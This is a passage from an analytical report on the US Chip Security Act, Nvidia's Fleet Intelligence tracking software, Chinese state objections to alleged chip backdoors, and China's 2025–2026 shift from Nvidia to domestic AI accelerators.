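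This is an export control, not a tracking mandate, but it supports Hoefer's objection that a chip's location doesn't reveal whom it serves. A timed location check would pass a chip in Johor that spends all day training a model for a company in Hangzhou. To enforce the new rule, Commerce needs to know who the customers are and how much computing they use. It could get that information from contracts and billing records, but officials who find those unreliable would have a reason to want chips to report more than their location.

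### Nvidia's own requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, optional software for data-centre operators. According to Eastland, Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia changed course and announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate three days later. IANS describes the providers as "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The software would verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*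 adds that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide, if both counts include the same kinds of chip. The new requirement should raise the number, but Nvidia has not extended the requirement to all foreign buyers, and it does not cover the large American cloud companies.

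No statute made Nvidia require its tracking software, so the requirement does not count as a chip tracking mandate. A provider in Singapore may not notice much difference, since it must run the software to remain a customer and American officials can audit the results. If the bill failed, Nvidia would still be tracking some exported chips for the US government, and Beijing would still have something to object to. A mandate would therefore add less to Chinese distrust than it would have a year ago, when the software was optional.

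### The bill in December 2026

Huang's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December gave supporters a final boost. Media reports had linked him to a woman suspected of spying for China, and senators wanted to know about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied giving the woman confidential information and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

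Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding the three bills to the final defence package. Eastland's sources said he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed and that the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released or passed the package. Inclusion was not guaranteed, since Nvidia, with help from the White House, had got another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's package. But Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, and the bill is now more likely than not to pass. Its final wording could still differ from the June text.

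### What officials say the tracking is for

Supporters mostly describe the bill as a way to keep American chips from China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race." John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, wants to know where every exported chip goes, and Eastland quotes her as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

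Scott opened the December hearing in the same spirit, predicting that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said that the country needed to rein in the unlimited development of AI, and an agreement with China would also rest on that premise. But she then said that, whatever people thought about regulation, nobody wanted the Chinese military to use American AI.

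FDD Action makes the strategic case for tracking. It cites an estimate that American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027, and it argues that a shortage of computing power is the main constraint on Chinese developers. On this view, every smuggled chip reduces the American lead. A Chinese negotiator would take this argument to mean that the tracking exists to keep China behind.

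The bill also has a more commercial purpose. The May 2025 text opens with findings that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide and that better security could allow larger and faster shipments to partners. Huizenga's later versions call for Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. This would benefit a buyer in the Gulf but not China, which is on the list of embargoed countries on which the June text bases its main definition of a "destination of concern".

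None of these sponsors or officials, and none of the three versions of the bill, describes tracking as groundwork for an agreement with China. The closest any version came was a clause in the two 2025 texts that let Commerce consider extra mechanisms to serve "any national security or foreign policy objective of the United States". A future administration might have argued that verifying an AI agreement was such an objective. By June 2026 that clause no longer appeared in the list of reasons for improving the mechanisms, which now covers compliance with export controls, smuggling, American technological leadership and the concerns of industry.

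Even the CAIS Action Fund, whose parent organisation works on AI safety, defends the bill as a way to prevent chips from being diverted to foreign adversaries. The idea that export controls could serve as a trial for treaty verification comes from outside analysts such as Avellar and Grunewald.

Some sponsors may have had an agreement in mind. Legislators often support a measure for reasons they leave out of press releases, and talk of future cooperation with Beijing could lose a bill the votes it needs from China hawks. But Chinese officials have to go by what Washington has said and done in public. An American negotiator who later offered a similar check as a shared safeguard would have to explain why its original sponsors had described it as a way to win a race against China.

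## What Chinese regulators and state media objected to

Chinese officials objected to chip tracking long before any mandate was close to becoming law. On 31 July 2025, less than three months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. State media repeated the accusation for about three weeks. A year later, as the bill moved towards passage, Chinese spokespeople responded to American chip measures in the terms of a trade dispute.

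### The summons of 31 July 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened relative of the H100, in late 2023 to stay within American export limits. Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. According to Asia Times, Reuters then reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion. The CAC summoned Nvidia two days after that report. Washington had just loosened its controls on this chip, so anger at export controls can hardly explain the summons.

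The CAC gave three grounds, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates in full. The CAC said that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips, that American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. The official English version, in Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), words the first ground a little more carefully: the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks".

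The reference to lawmakers almost certainly means the Chip Security Act. Geopolitechs considers the American plans for location checks the key reason the CAC acted, and the main way this case differs from earlier Chinese investigations of American chipmakers. This makes the summons the best single piece of evidence that Beijing objects to tracking itself and not only to the export controls behind it.

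It was a weak case against the H20, though. The CAC did not name the experts or identify any function in the chip. No American law required Nvidia to build in tracking, and Tang noted at the time that the bill had not advanced since its introduction. A company can also have a technology without having put it in a given product.

The CAC was at least right about Nvidia's ability to track its chips. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately admitted the company could build location tracking into its advanced chips. There is no comparable admission about remote shutdown.

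The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. All three let a regulator that finds a significant risk summon the company responsible and require it to fix the problem. The Personal Information Protection Law also lets the regulator order an outside audit. The CAC asked only for an explanation and supporting documents.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the possible fines were small. Geopolitechs puts the maximum for a company that refuses to fix a security defect at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Nvidia had more to fear from a cybersecurity review, which is a separate procedure. The CAC began reviewing the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed it on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

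Little is known about how the summons ended. On 22 August 2025 Huang said that China had asked about security backdoors and that Nvidia had made it very clear the H20 had none, as 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service. The CAC does not appear to have published a finding, fined Nvidia or opened a formal review. It may have accepted the documents or preferred to leave the question open.

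### Nvidia's answer

On the day of the summons, Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The denial does not quite answer the CAC, because a location check would not give anyone remote access or control, so Nvidia could have built one in and still made that statement truthfully.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a switch for disabling chips is itself a weakness, because an attacker who gained control of it would have the same power as its intended operator. He says good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure is fatal, whereas a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them, and Reber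 thinks it would make no sense to add flaws on purpose.

Reber also cites the Clipper chip. Researchers found flaws in it that attackers could have exploited, and the government's access put users off even before anyone abused it. Advocates of kill switches sometimes compare them to the functions for finding or wiping a lost phone. Reber replies that the phone's owner controls those functions and can choose not to use them.

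Reber does not mention location verification. He approves of monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent, which left Nvidia free to release Fleet Intelligence four months later. His distinction between monitoring with and without consent has been harder to apply since November 2026, because some cloud providers abroad can no longer decline that software.

Reber's argument also counts against some forms of joint verification, because an attacker could still try to take over a kill switch that two governments control together. It applies to the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier, which would lock a chip when the rival blocs' processors disagreed. It is much weaker against a shared location check that cannot lock anything.

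### How state media took up the charge

Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the commentary pages of the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, wrote a commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" for the *People's Daily Commentary* account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, with an accompanying video. The day after the summons, newspapers around the world reported that the *People's Daily* had published it. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, points out that the printed paper never carried it.

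The distinction matters because the leadership uses the printed paper, which has at most 20 pages a day, to make its views known. Commentaries that speak for the leadership carry the byline "People's Daily commentator". Meng instead signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". The China Media Project interprets the post as an attack designed to spread online, similar to how officials use the combative *Global Times*. The post was still official pressure, but Beijing could later drop it without contradicting its leaders.

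A day after Nvidia denied having backdoors, Meng urged the company to prove its products safe, Jiang (2025) reported in *‘How can we trust you?’*. Notebookcheck's *China linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips* quotes him as demanding "convincing security proofs". No demonstration can prove that a closed chip has no backdoor, so Nvidia could not have met the demand in full, and Beijing was free to decide when, if ever, the proof was good enough.

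The most technical criticism came on the weekend of 9 and 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Schneider and Zhang, in *H20 Hate From Official China*, summarise its suggestions for how a backdoor might work. Designers could make the chip shut down when a physical measurement passed a threshold, or alter the firmware that starts it. Software updates could introduce hidden vulnerabilities, and developers who depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would find it hard to switch. All of these are possible with a closed foreign chip, but Yuyuan Tantian apparently did not show that Nvidia had done any of them.

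The same article also claimed that the H20 could not meet the needs of training models with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. It put the chip's energy efficiency at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, against 0.5 to 1.0 for other advanced chips. It concluded that "we certainly have the option not to buy it", as translated in Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

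Zeng wrote the 17 August commentary for Xinhua in English and aimed it at Washington. By then Reuters had reported the trackers hidden in server shipments, so Zeng could cite a documented case of American surveillance, while the CAC had only had a proposal to cite. Zeng also quoted Reber's remark, which Nvidia had published under Chinese pressure, that a kill switch is like a car dealer keeping a remote control for your parking brake.

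etnet's *【關稅戰】官媒：芯片「後門」如「內鬼」，警惕「後期破解」招數* reported that CCTV News returned to the subject on 22 August with a general explanation of backdoors. The explanation distinguished between backdoors that the manufacturer builds in, remote-access functions that outsiders later break into, and malicious code that criminals slip into software or components. Its two examples of actual incidents, an attack on a Chinese energy-technology company and a compromised component in a Chinese brand of television, did not involve American AI chips.

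CCTV's expert, Yan Huaizhi, compared an American backdoor to an electronic key that a seller hides in a smart lock. The seller could use it to enter your home or lock you out. Yan called this "technological hegemony" and warned that Americans could cut off electricity, paralyse communications or even take control of military equipment.

### The objections compared with the bill

These texts contain four different complaints, and the Chip Security Act gives them very different amounts of support.

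| Objection | Who raised it | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | The CAC, Zeng, CCTV News | It requires checks on diversion and lets the Commerce Department record each chip's location and user. It does not require access to the owner's data, but the May 2025 version ordered a study of checks on workloads. |
| Remote disabling | The CAC, Yuyuan Tantian, Zeng, CCTV News | It does not require a kill switch. The May 2025 version ordered a study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips. Later versions exclude kill switches without banning them. |
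| Unilateral control | Zeng, CCTV News | The Commerce Department writes the rules and can demand the data. China has no say in either. |
| Poor product value | Yuyuan Tantian | Nothing. The H20 is weak because Nvidia designed it to meet American export limits. |

Chinese officials were right that the United States wanted to know where chips were, but several made much broader claims about spying. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had warned that foreign manufacturers might be able to switch on cameras and microphones remotely. The warning covered foreign devices and software in general. An accelerator in a data centre has no camera or microphone, although it may process far more sensitive data than either would pick up.

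Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, supports this complaint more than the bill does. According to UDN's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the software runs on the customer's servers, continually collects basic operating information about the chips and their host machines, and sends it to an Nvidia-managed cloud service. A timed location check, by contrast, needs only a signed reply. The Taiwanese paper stresses that the software is not a remote switch and that it helps customers document their compliance. But a security official would still see a foreign program sending regular reports out of the data centre.

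Zeng overstated the bill by writing that it "would force manufacturers to embed location trackers in chips", since even the May 2025 version allowed software or physical checks. His claim that it could "potentially allow" remote disabling was better supported, because the Commerce Department could have made some of the measures it studied compulsory.

That suspicion has since become harder to dismiss. Ynet reports that Foster, who co-sponsored the current bill, plans a stricter bill for early 2027 that would revive his idea of chips that run only with a valid licence. A Chinese official would be roughly right to call the current bill a first step in Foster's plan.

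Only the complaint about unilateral control accurately describes every version of the bill. It is also the complaint that joint verification would address most directly. The complaint about the H20's value is unrelated to tracking, so dropping the bill would not resolve it.

### The replies of 2026

China had its first good occasion to repeat the backdoor charge in July 2026, when senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence package. Chow reported that Liu Chang, the Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Liu asked the United States to stop politicising and weaponising trade and technology and stop "blocking and hobbling" Chinese companies. His quoted statement does not mention tracking, surveillance or remote shutdown.

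The replies in November were angrier but similar in substance. On 12 November, reporters asked about a Chinese university that had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching" national security and to discriminatory lists, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

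Five days later her colleague Guo Jiakun responded to the American rule on renting chips abroad by accusing Washington of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese government's usual term for American law that applies to people and companies in other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day but also asked for "consultation and cooperation" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

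The wording may differ only because the spokespeople were responding to different things. The November rule restricts who may use chips and does not require the chips to report anything, so a complaint about backdoors would not have applied to it. Beijing also had a product to warn people about in July 2025, when Nvidia was about to send hundreds of thousands of chips to China. By 17 November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper-generation products there, including the H200, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

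Nvidia's announcement of 30 November was a better test because it made tracking software compulsory for some foreign customers. Beijing said little about it in the following days. When reporters asked Guo on 4 December about Huang's Senate testimony, Guo opposed drawing ideological lines and "politicising" economic and technological questions, according to ABC Color's *China se opone a politizar la tecnología tras comparecencia de Huang* (2026). A Global Times (2026) article that day quoted Huang's description of Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling and did not criticise it.

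Four days of restraint do not prove much. Nvidia had not yet made clear when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to providers that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Chinese officials may object once the requirement affects a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia. None of these official replies between July and early December 2026 includes the backdoor charge, although Beijing does not seem to have withdrawn it.

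Chinese critics still objected to unilateral control, but in different words. They used "long-arm jurisdiction" to object to Washington making rules for people outside its territory. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told Global Times that the November rule amounted to "extraterritorial control over global digital infrastructure". He also complained that it exempted eligible American companies but set stricter limits on foreign ones. A verification system that bound both countries equally would address that criticism.

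### Security concern or bargaining

If Chinese officials really feared backdoors in 2025, they could be wary of any chip with American-designed functions, including one offered under a treaty. But they may have accused US chips of having backdoors as a bargaining tactic or to help Huawei sell more of its own, in which case they could drop the accusation once they had something to gain from an agreement.

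There is good evidence that Chinese officials' concern about spying was real. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance Chinese authorities sent to companies that summer was strongest for government and national security work. The Ministry of State Security recommended domestic chips and operating systems for people in key confidential posts. This focus on sensitive work is roughly what you would expect from officials worried about spying. If they only wanted to help Huawei, they would have had more reason to push domestic chips everywhere. The hidden trackers also showed that American agents were tampering with some shipments.

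The timing of the CAC's summons could reflect bargaining, a new security concern, or both. Chinese companies bought the H20 before April 2025, apparently without any summons, and the CAC objected only after the US had allowed sales to resume. The summons also followed two days of trade talks in Sweden, which suggests bargaining. But the Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, while sales were halted, and it gave the regulators a new reason to worry.

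Some later behaviour is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of Nvidia's chips. In *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*, Buckley and Barnes report that, according to officials, the Ministry of State Security set up a team to help Chinese companies acquire or smuggle AI chips. The ministry had previously warned the public about foreign backdoors. El Balad's *رغم الحظر الأمريكي.. الصين تنجح في شراء رقائق إلكترونية من واشنطن* reports AFP's finding that the cybersecurity school of Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the military, paid 796,000 yuan for two H200s. The university's management school bought two more.

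Four chips are weak evidence of national policy, and the buyers may have kept them off outside networks. The ministry might also think the chips are risky but worth having. But if the ministry does help to smuggle them, then Chinese officials can accept some risk of backdoors in American hardware when they want the computing power badly enough.

Schneider and Zhang offer what I find the most plausible account, namely that different parts of the government wanted different things.

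The security agencies distrust foreign technology and hoped that pressure would push Nvidia to fight the tracking bills in Washington. Officials in charge of industry wanted to steer buyers towards Huawei and perhaps get lower prices from Nvidia. Diplomats could argue that the return of the H20 was no great favour and that China owed nothing in exchange. On this account, the security concern was real, but it became a public campaign because that also suited other ministries.

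Better evidence could show which motive matters most. If the CAC published a technical finding or used its power to order an audit, that would suggest it wanted to know what was in the chip. If it dropped the matter after a price cut or tariff concession, without any hardware change, that would suggest it was bargaining. Its treatment of other suppliers would also be evidence, since a regulator worried about remote shutdown should ask the same questions about AMD's chips. The most useful test for a future agreement would be offering to let Chinese engineers inspect the chip's design and firmware. Officials with a real security concern would have a strong reason to accept, while those who mainly wanted to protect Huawei would look for another objection.

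### Whether anyone rejected verification itself

None of these Chinese statements rejects verification itself. The CAC and Meng asked for a form of it, since they wanted Nvidia to prove something about its hardware to a foreign government. Zeng ended by writing that China was ready to "address genuine security issues through dialogue" and to take part in global AI governance. Yan used the hidden key comparison to condemn a seller who keeps secret access, which is different from an arrangement in which both parties know about the lock and each holds a key.

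But nobody had asked these officials and writers about a shared system, so their silence doesn't show that they would accept one. One of their arguments would apply to such a system whoever ran it. CCTV's second type of backdoor is a remote-access function that the manufacturer installs openly and an outsider later breaks into. Joint verification that relied on messages to and from the chip would create this kind of vulnerability in Chinese data centres, even if Beijing also held the keys.

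## China's shift to domestic accelerators and its causes

In the summer of 2025, China complained about tracking and pressed companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Domestic accelerators have since taken much of the market. *China Investigates NVIDIA's H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks* (Ticong, 2025), published the day after China summoned Nvidia, suggested that the Chip Security Act was backfiring because it had helped trigger the suspicion that threatened Nvidia's sales. If so, the mandate changed China's behaviour while it was still only a proposal.

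The dates don't support the claim that US tracking mandates caused this shift very well. Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese chips before Congress had a tracking bill, and for most of its later steps it reportedly had another reason or gave none.

### Before the tracking bills

The clearest early case is China's 2023 ban on Micron's memory chips in critical infrastructure. Asia Financial's *China Blocks Use of Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centres* links the ban to Micron's later decision to stop selling server chips in China. Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act two years after the ban, so the bill cannot have caused it.

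Regulators turned to AI chips next. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that they were discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and encouraging them to use domestic accelerators. The guidance was informal and had limited effect. Nvidia still sold just over $17 billion of products in China in the financial year that covered most of 2024, most of them H20s, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*. Beijing repeated its advice about the H20 in August 2025, but no tracking bill existed when it gave that advice in 2024.

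Huawei was also preparing for a market without Nvidia. It unveiled the Ascend 920 in April 2025, a few weeks before Cotton introduced his bill.

### The H20 in 2025

Washington stopped H20 sales before Beijing did, when it began requiring a special licence for each export in April 2025. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*.

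In a trade deal that followed talks in London in June, China agreed to resume shipments of rare-earth minerals and the United States agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again, Asia Times reported. Sales did not restart at once because the US Commerce Department had its largest backlog of licence applications in more than 30 years, which held up hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, said that Chinese companies were already making deals with other suppliers.

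Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in its second financial quarter, which ended on 27 July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. Legal sales of Nvidia's main product for China had therefore already fallen to zero when the CAC summoned the company four days later to make its first complaint about tracking.

After Beijing summoned Nvidia, a new directive told Chinese companies to stop buying its H20 chips over security concerns, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia halted production and was left with about 700,000 chips that it had promised to Chinese customers. This is the only Chinese purchasing decision since 2025 whose stated reason clearly matches the complaint about tracking.

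Even here, remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick are a competing explanation. He said on television in July that America was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that senior Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and that this led officials to look for ways to restrict purchases. Lutnick spoke about two weeks before the summons, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of his remarks from that of the tracking bill.

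### The orders of autumn 2025

In September the CAC went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this chip for China to meet American export limits. The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* notes that earlier guidance had covered only the H20. The order came just after China accused Nvidia of breaking competition law when it bought the networking company Mellanox.

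The reported reason was the performance and supply of Chinese chips, not tracking. According to diena.lt's *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*, regulators had concluded that Chinese processors now performed about as well. Chinese chipmakers expected to triple their combined output of AI chips the following year, and officials thought that would be enough to meet demand.

It is not clear how many sales the order prevented. According to the same account, several companies planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. But *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, says major Chinese companies showed little interest in the 6000D at first because they thought it was too expensive for what it could do and hoped Washington would soon allow sales of a better chip.

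In November 2025, Reuters reported that regulators had gone on to order state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, which affected every foreign supplier. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. At least one developer, in the north-west, suspended a project that was going to use Nvidia chips.

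Reuters' sources did not know whether the order applied nationwide. If it did, it could reach most of the industry, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. AI data-centre projects have drawn more than $100 billion of it since 2021. The order came during a pause in the trade dispute, which makes it harder to explain as a bargaining move. Asia Financial presents it as part of China's drive for self-sufficiency.

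### The H200 in 2026

President Trump cleared sales of the much more powerful H200 in December 2025. Beijing responded more slowly and less consistently than it had to the weaker chips.

Officials from China's planning and industry ministries first asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and what for. The officials were considering import limits that would depend on how many domestic accelerators a company bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In January, Chinese customs told its agents that the chip could not enter the country, and other officials told companies to buy it only if necessary. One source called this "basically a ban for now". TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026) adds that officials gave no reason. Reuters' sources could not tell whether Beijing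 wanted to block the chip for good, help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in trade talks.

The American terms were also unattractive. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, each chip had to pass through the United States for third-party testing, importers paid a 25 per cent tariff there, and China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers. A Chinese security official might well have disliked the testing, because it gave Americans another opportunity, after the hidden trackers, to tamper with shipments. But that worry would have come from the licence terms and the trackers, not from the Chip Security Act.

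On his flight home from Beijing in May 2026, Trump said China had chosen not to approve the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. During his visit, Chinese customs had added another Nvidia product, the RTX 5090D V2, to its list of banned goods (Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*). This graphics card is made for gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers were also buying it.

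Beijing relaxed its position in the summer. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 shipments were still "trivial", although his department had approved about ten Chinese buyers (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The same month, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of the chips for training AI models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, under a tenth of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by the end of 2025. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running trained models.

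ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200 deliveries in August under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). American licences let each company buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

Anonymous sources told Reuters that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). The report attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the reported price of $27,000 each, those chips would cost about $16 billion, but Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation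 to China in the quarter that ended in October. Either Nvidia recorded most of the chips elsewhere or the stockpile is smaller than the sources believe.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Huang had resigned the week before over his relationship with the suspected spy. This latest interruption was therefore an American company's decision, made without a request from Beijing.

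### How much of the market Nvidia lost

Huang claimed in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. A year later, the market research company IDC estimated that Nvidia had still supplied 34 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Baptista and Pan reported IDC's figures for Reuters in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* puts Nvidia's share at 55 per cent for all of 2025.

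Based on IDC's growth rates, total shipments in the first half of 2025 were an estimated 1.9 million chips, compared with 2.008 million a year later.

| Period | Nvidia chips | Nvidia share | Huawei chips | Huawei share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 (calculated) | about 1.21 million | about 64% | just over 300,000 | about 16% |
| All of 2025 | not given | 55% | not given | not given |
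| January–June 2026 | 678,000 | 34% | 572,000 | 28% |

In one year, Nvidia's shipments fell by more than 500,000 chips, while combined shipments from all other suppliers nearly doubled, from about 690,000 to 1.33 million. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent of the market, Cambricon 5 per cent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 per cent and Hygon 3 per cent. These figures are for chips shipped, not computing power. An H200 performs about six times as well as an H20, so a small number of smuggled H200s could matter more than a large number of weaker chips.

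Huang and IDC measured different things. Huang meant the data-centre chips that Nvidia itself could sell in China, while IDC counted accelerators shipped in the country. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it included or whether it counted smuggled ones.

That still leaves 678,000 chips to account for. Few can have been licensed H200s, since Kessler called those shipments trivial in July. Known smuggling is also too small to explain the gap. In mid-2025, US officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Smuggling may have grown a great deal since then, but it would need to have grown enormously to account for the remaining chips.

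The most likely explanation is that IDC counted many cheaper cards that comply with the export rules, such as the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia has since stopped making that card, and its market price in China has doubled, so some buyers evidently still wanted it after the CAC's order. Whichever cards IDC counted, "zero" describes Nvidia's licensed business in its best chips, so it does not mean that China has stopped using Nvidia's products.

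### What Chinese buyers still wanted

Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips even though their government was cool towards the company. Their reported H200 orders at the end of 2025 were worth about $54 billion, and Nvidia had only 700,000 of the chips in stock. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The card performs about as well as the 6000D, which large buyers had turned down a year earlier. They accepted the new card because they no longer expected Washington to allow anything better, and computing power was still scarce. Nvidia told partners that they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for.

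Others bought on the grey market. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times its price a year earlier. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, carried in NDTV's *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns*, found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects are only planned.

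Public bodies were among the buyers. In August 2025, while state media were warning about backdoors, the air force's medical university in Xi'an invited bids for eight H200s to train a language model for medical AI and biosurveillance research. NDTV's *Explained* (2025) lists this tender and another for 384 H200s from a company owned by a county government in Jiangsu. A planned centre in Urumqi would combine more than 8,000 H200s with 4,500 servers using Huawei's Ascend 910C.

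Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 US rule against this "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). The same article mentions research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow into China.

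All this is strong evidence that fear of tracking did not deter most buyers. It is weaker evidence about the government, which would negotiate any agreement, because a company short of computing power may accept a risk that the Ministry of State Security would not. But the government's own conduct was also mixed. If Beijing required most licensed H200s to stay outside the mainland, it pushed Chinese companies to run them abroad, where American tracking is more likely to reach them. That would keep suspect hardware out of Chinese data centres, but it would not fit well with a main worry about Washington knowing where the chips were.

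### Testing the tracking explanation

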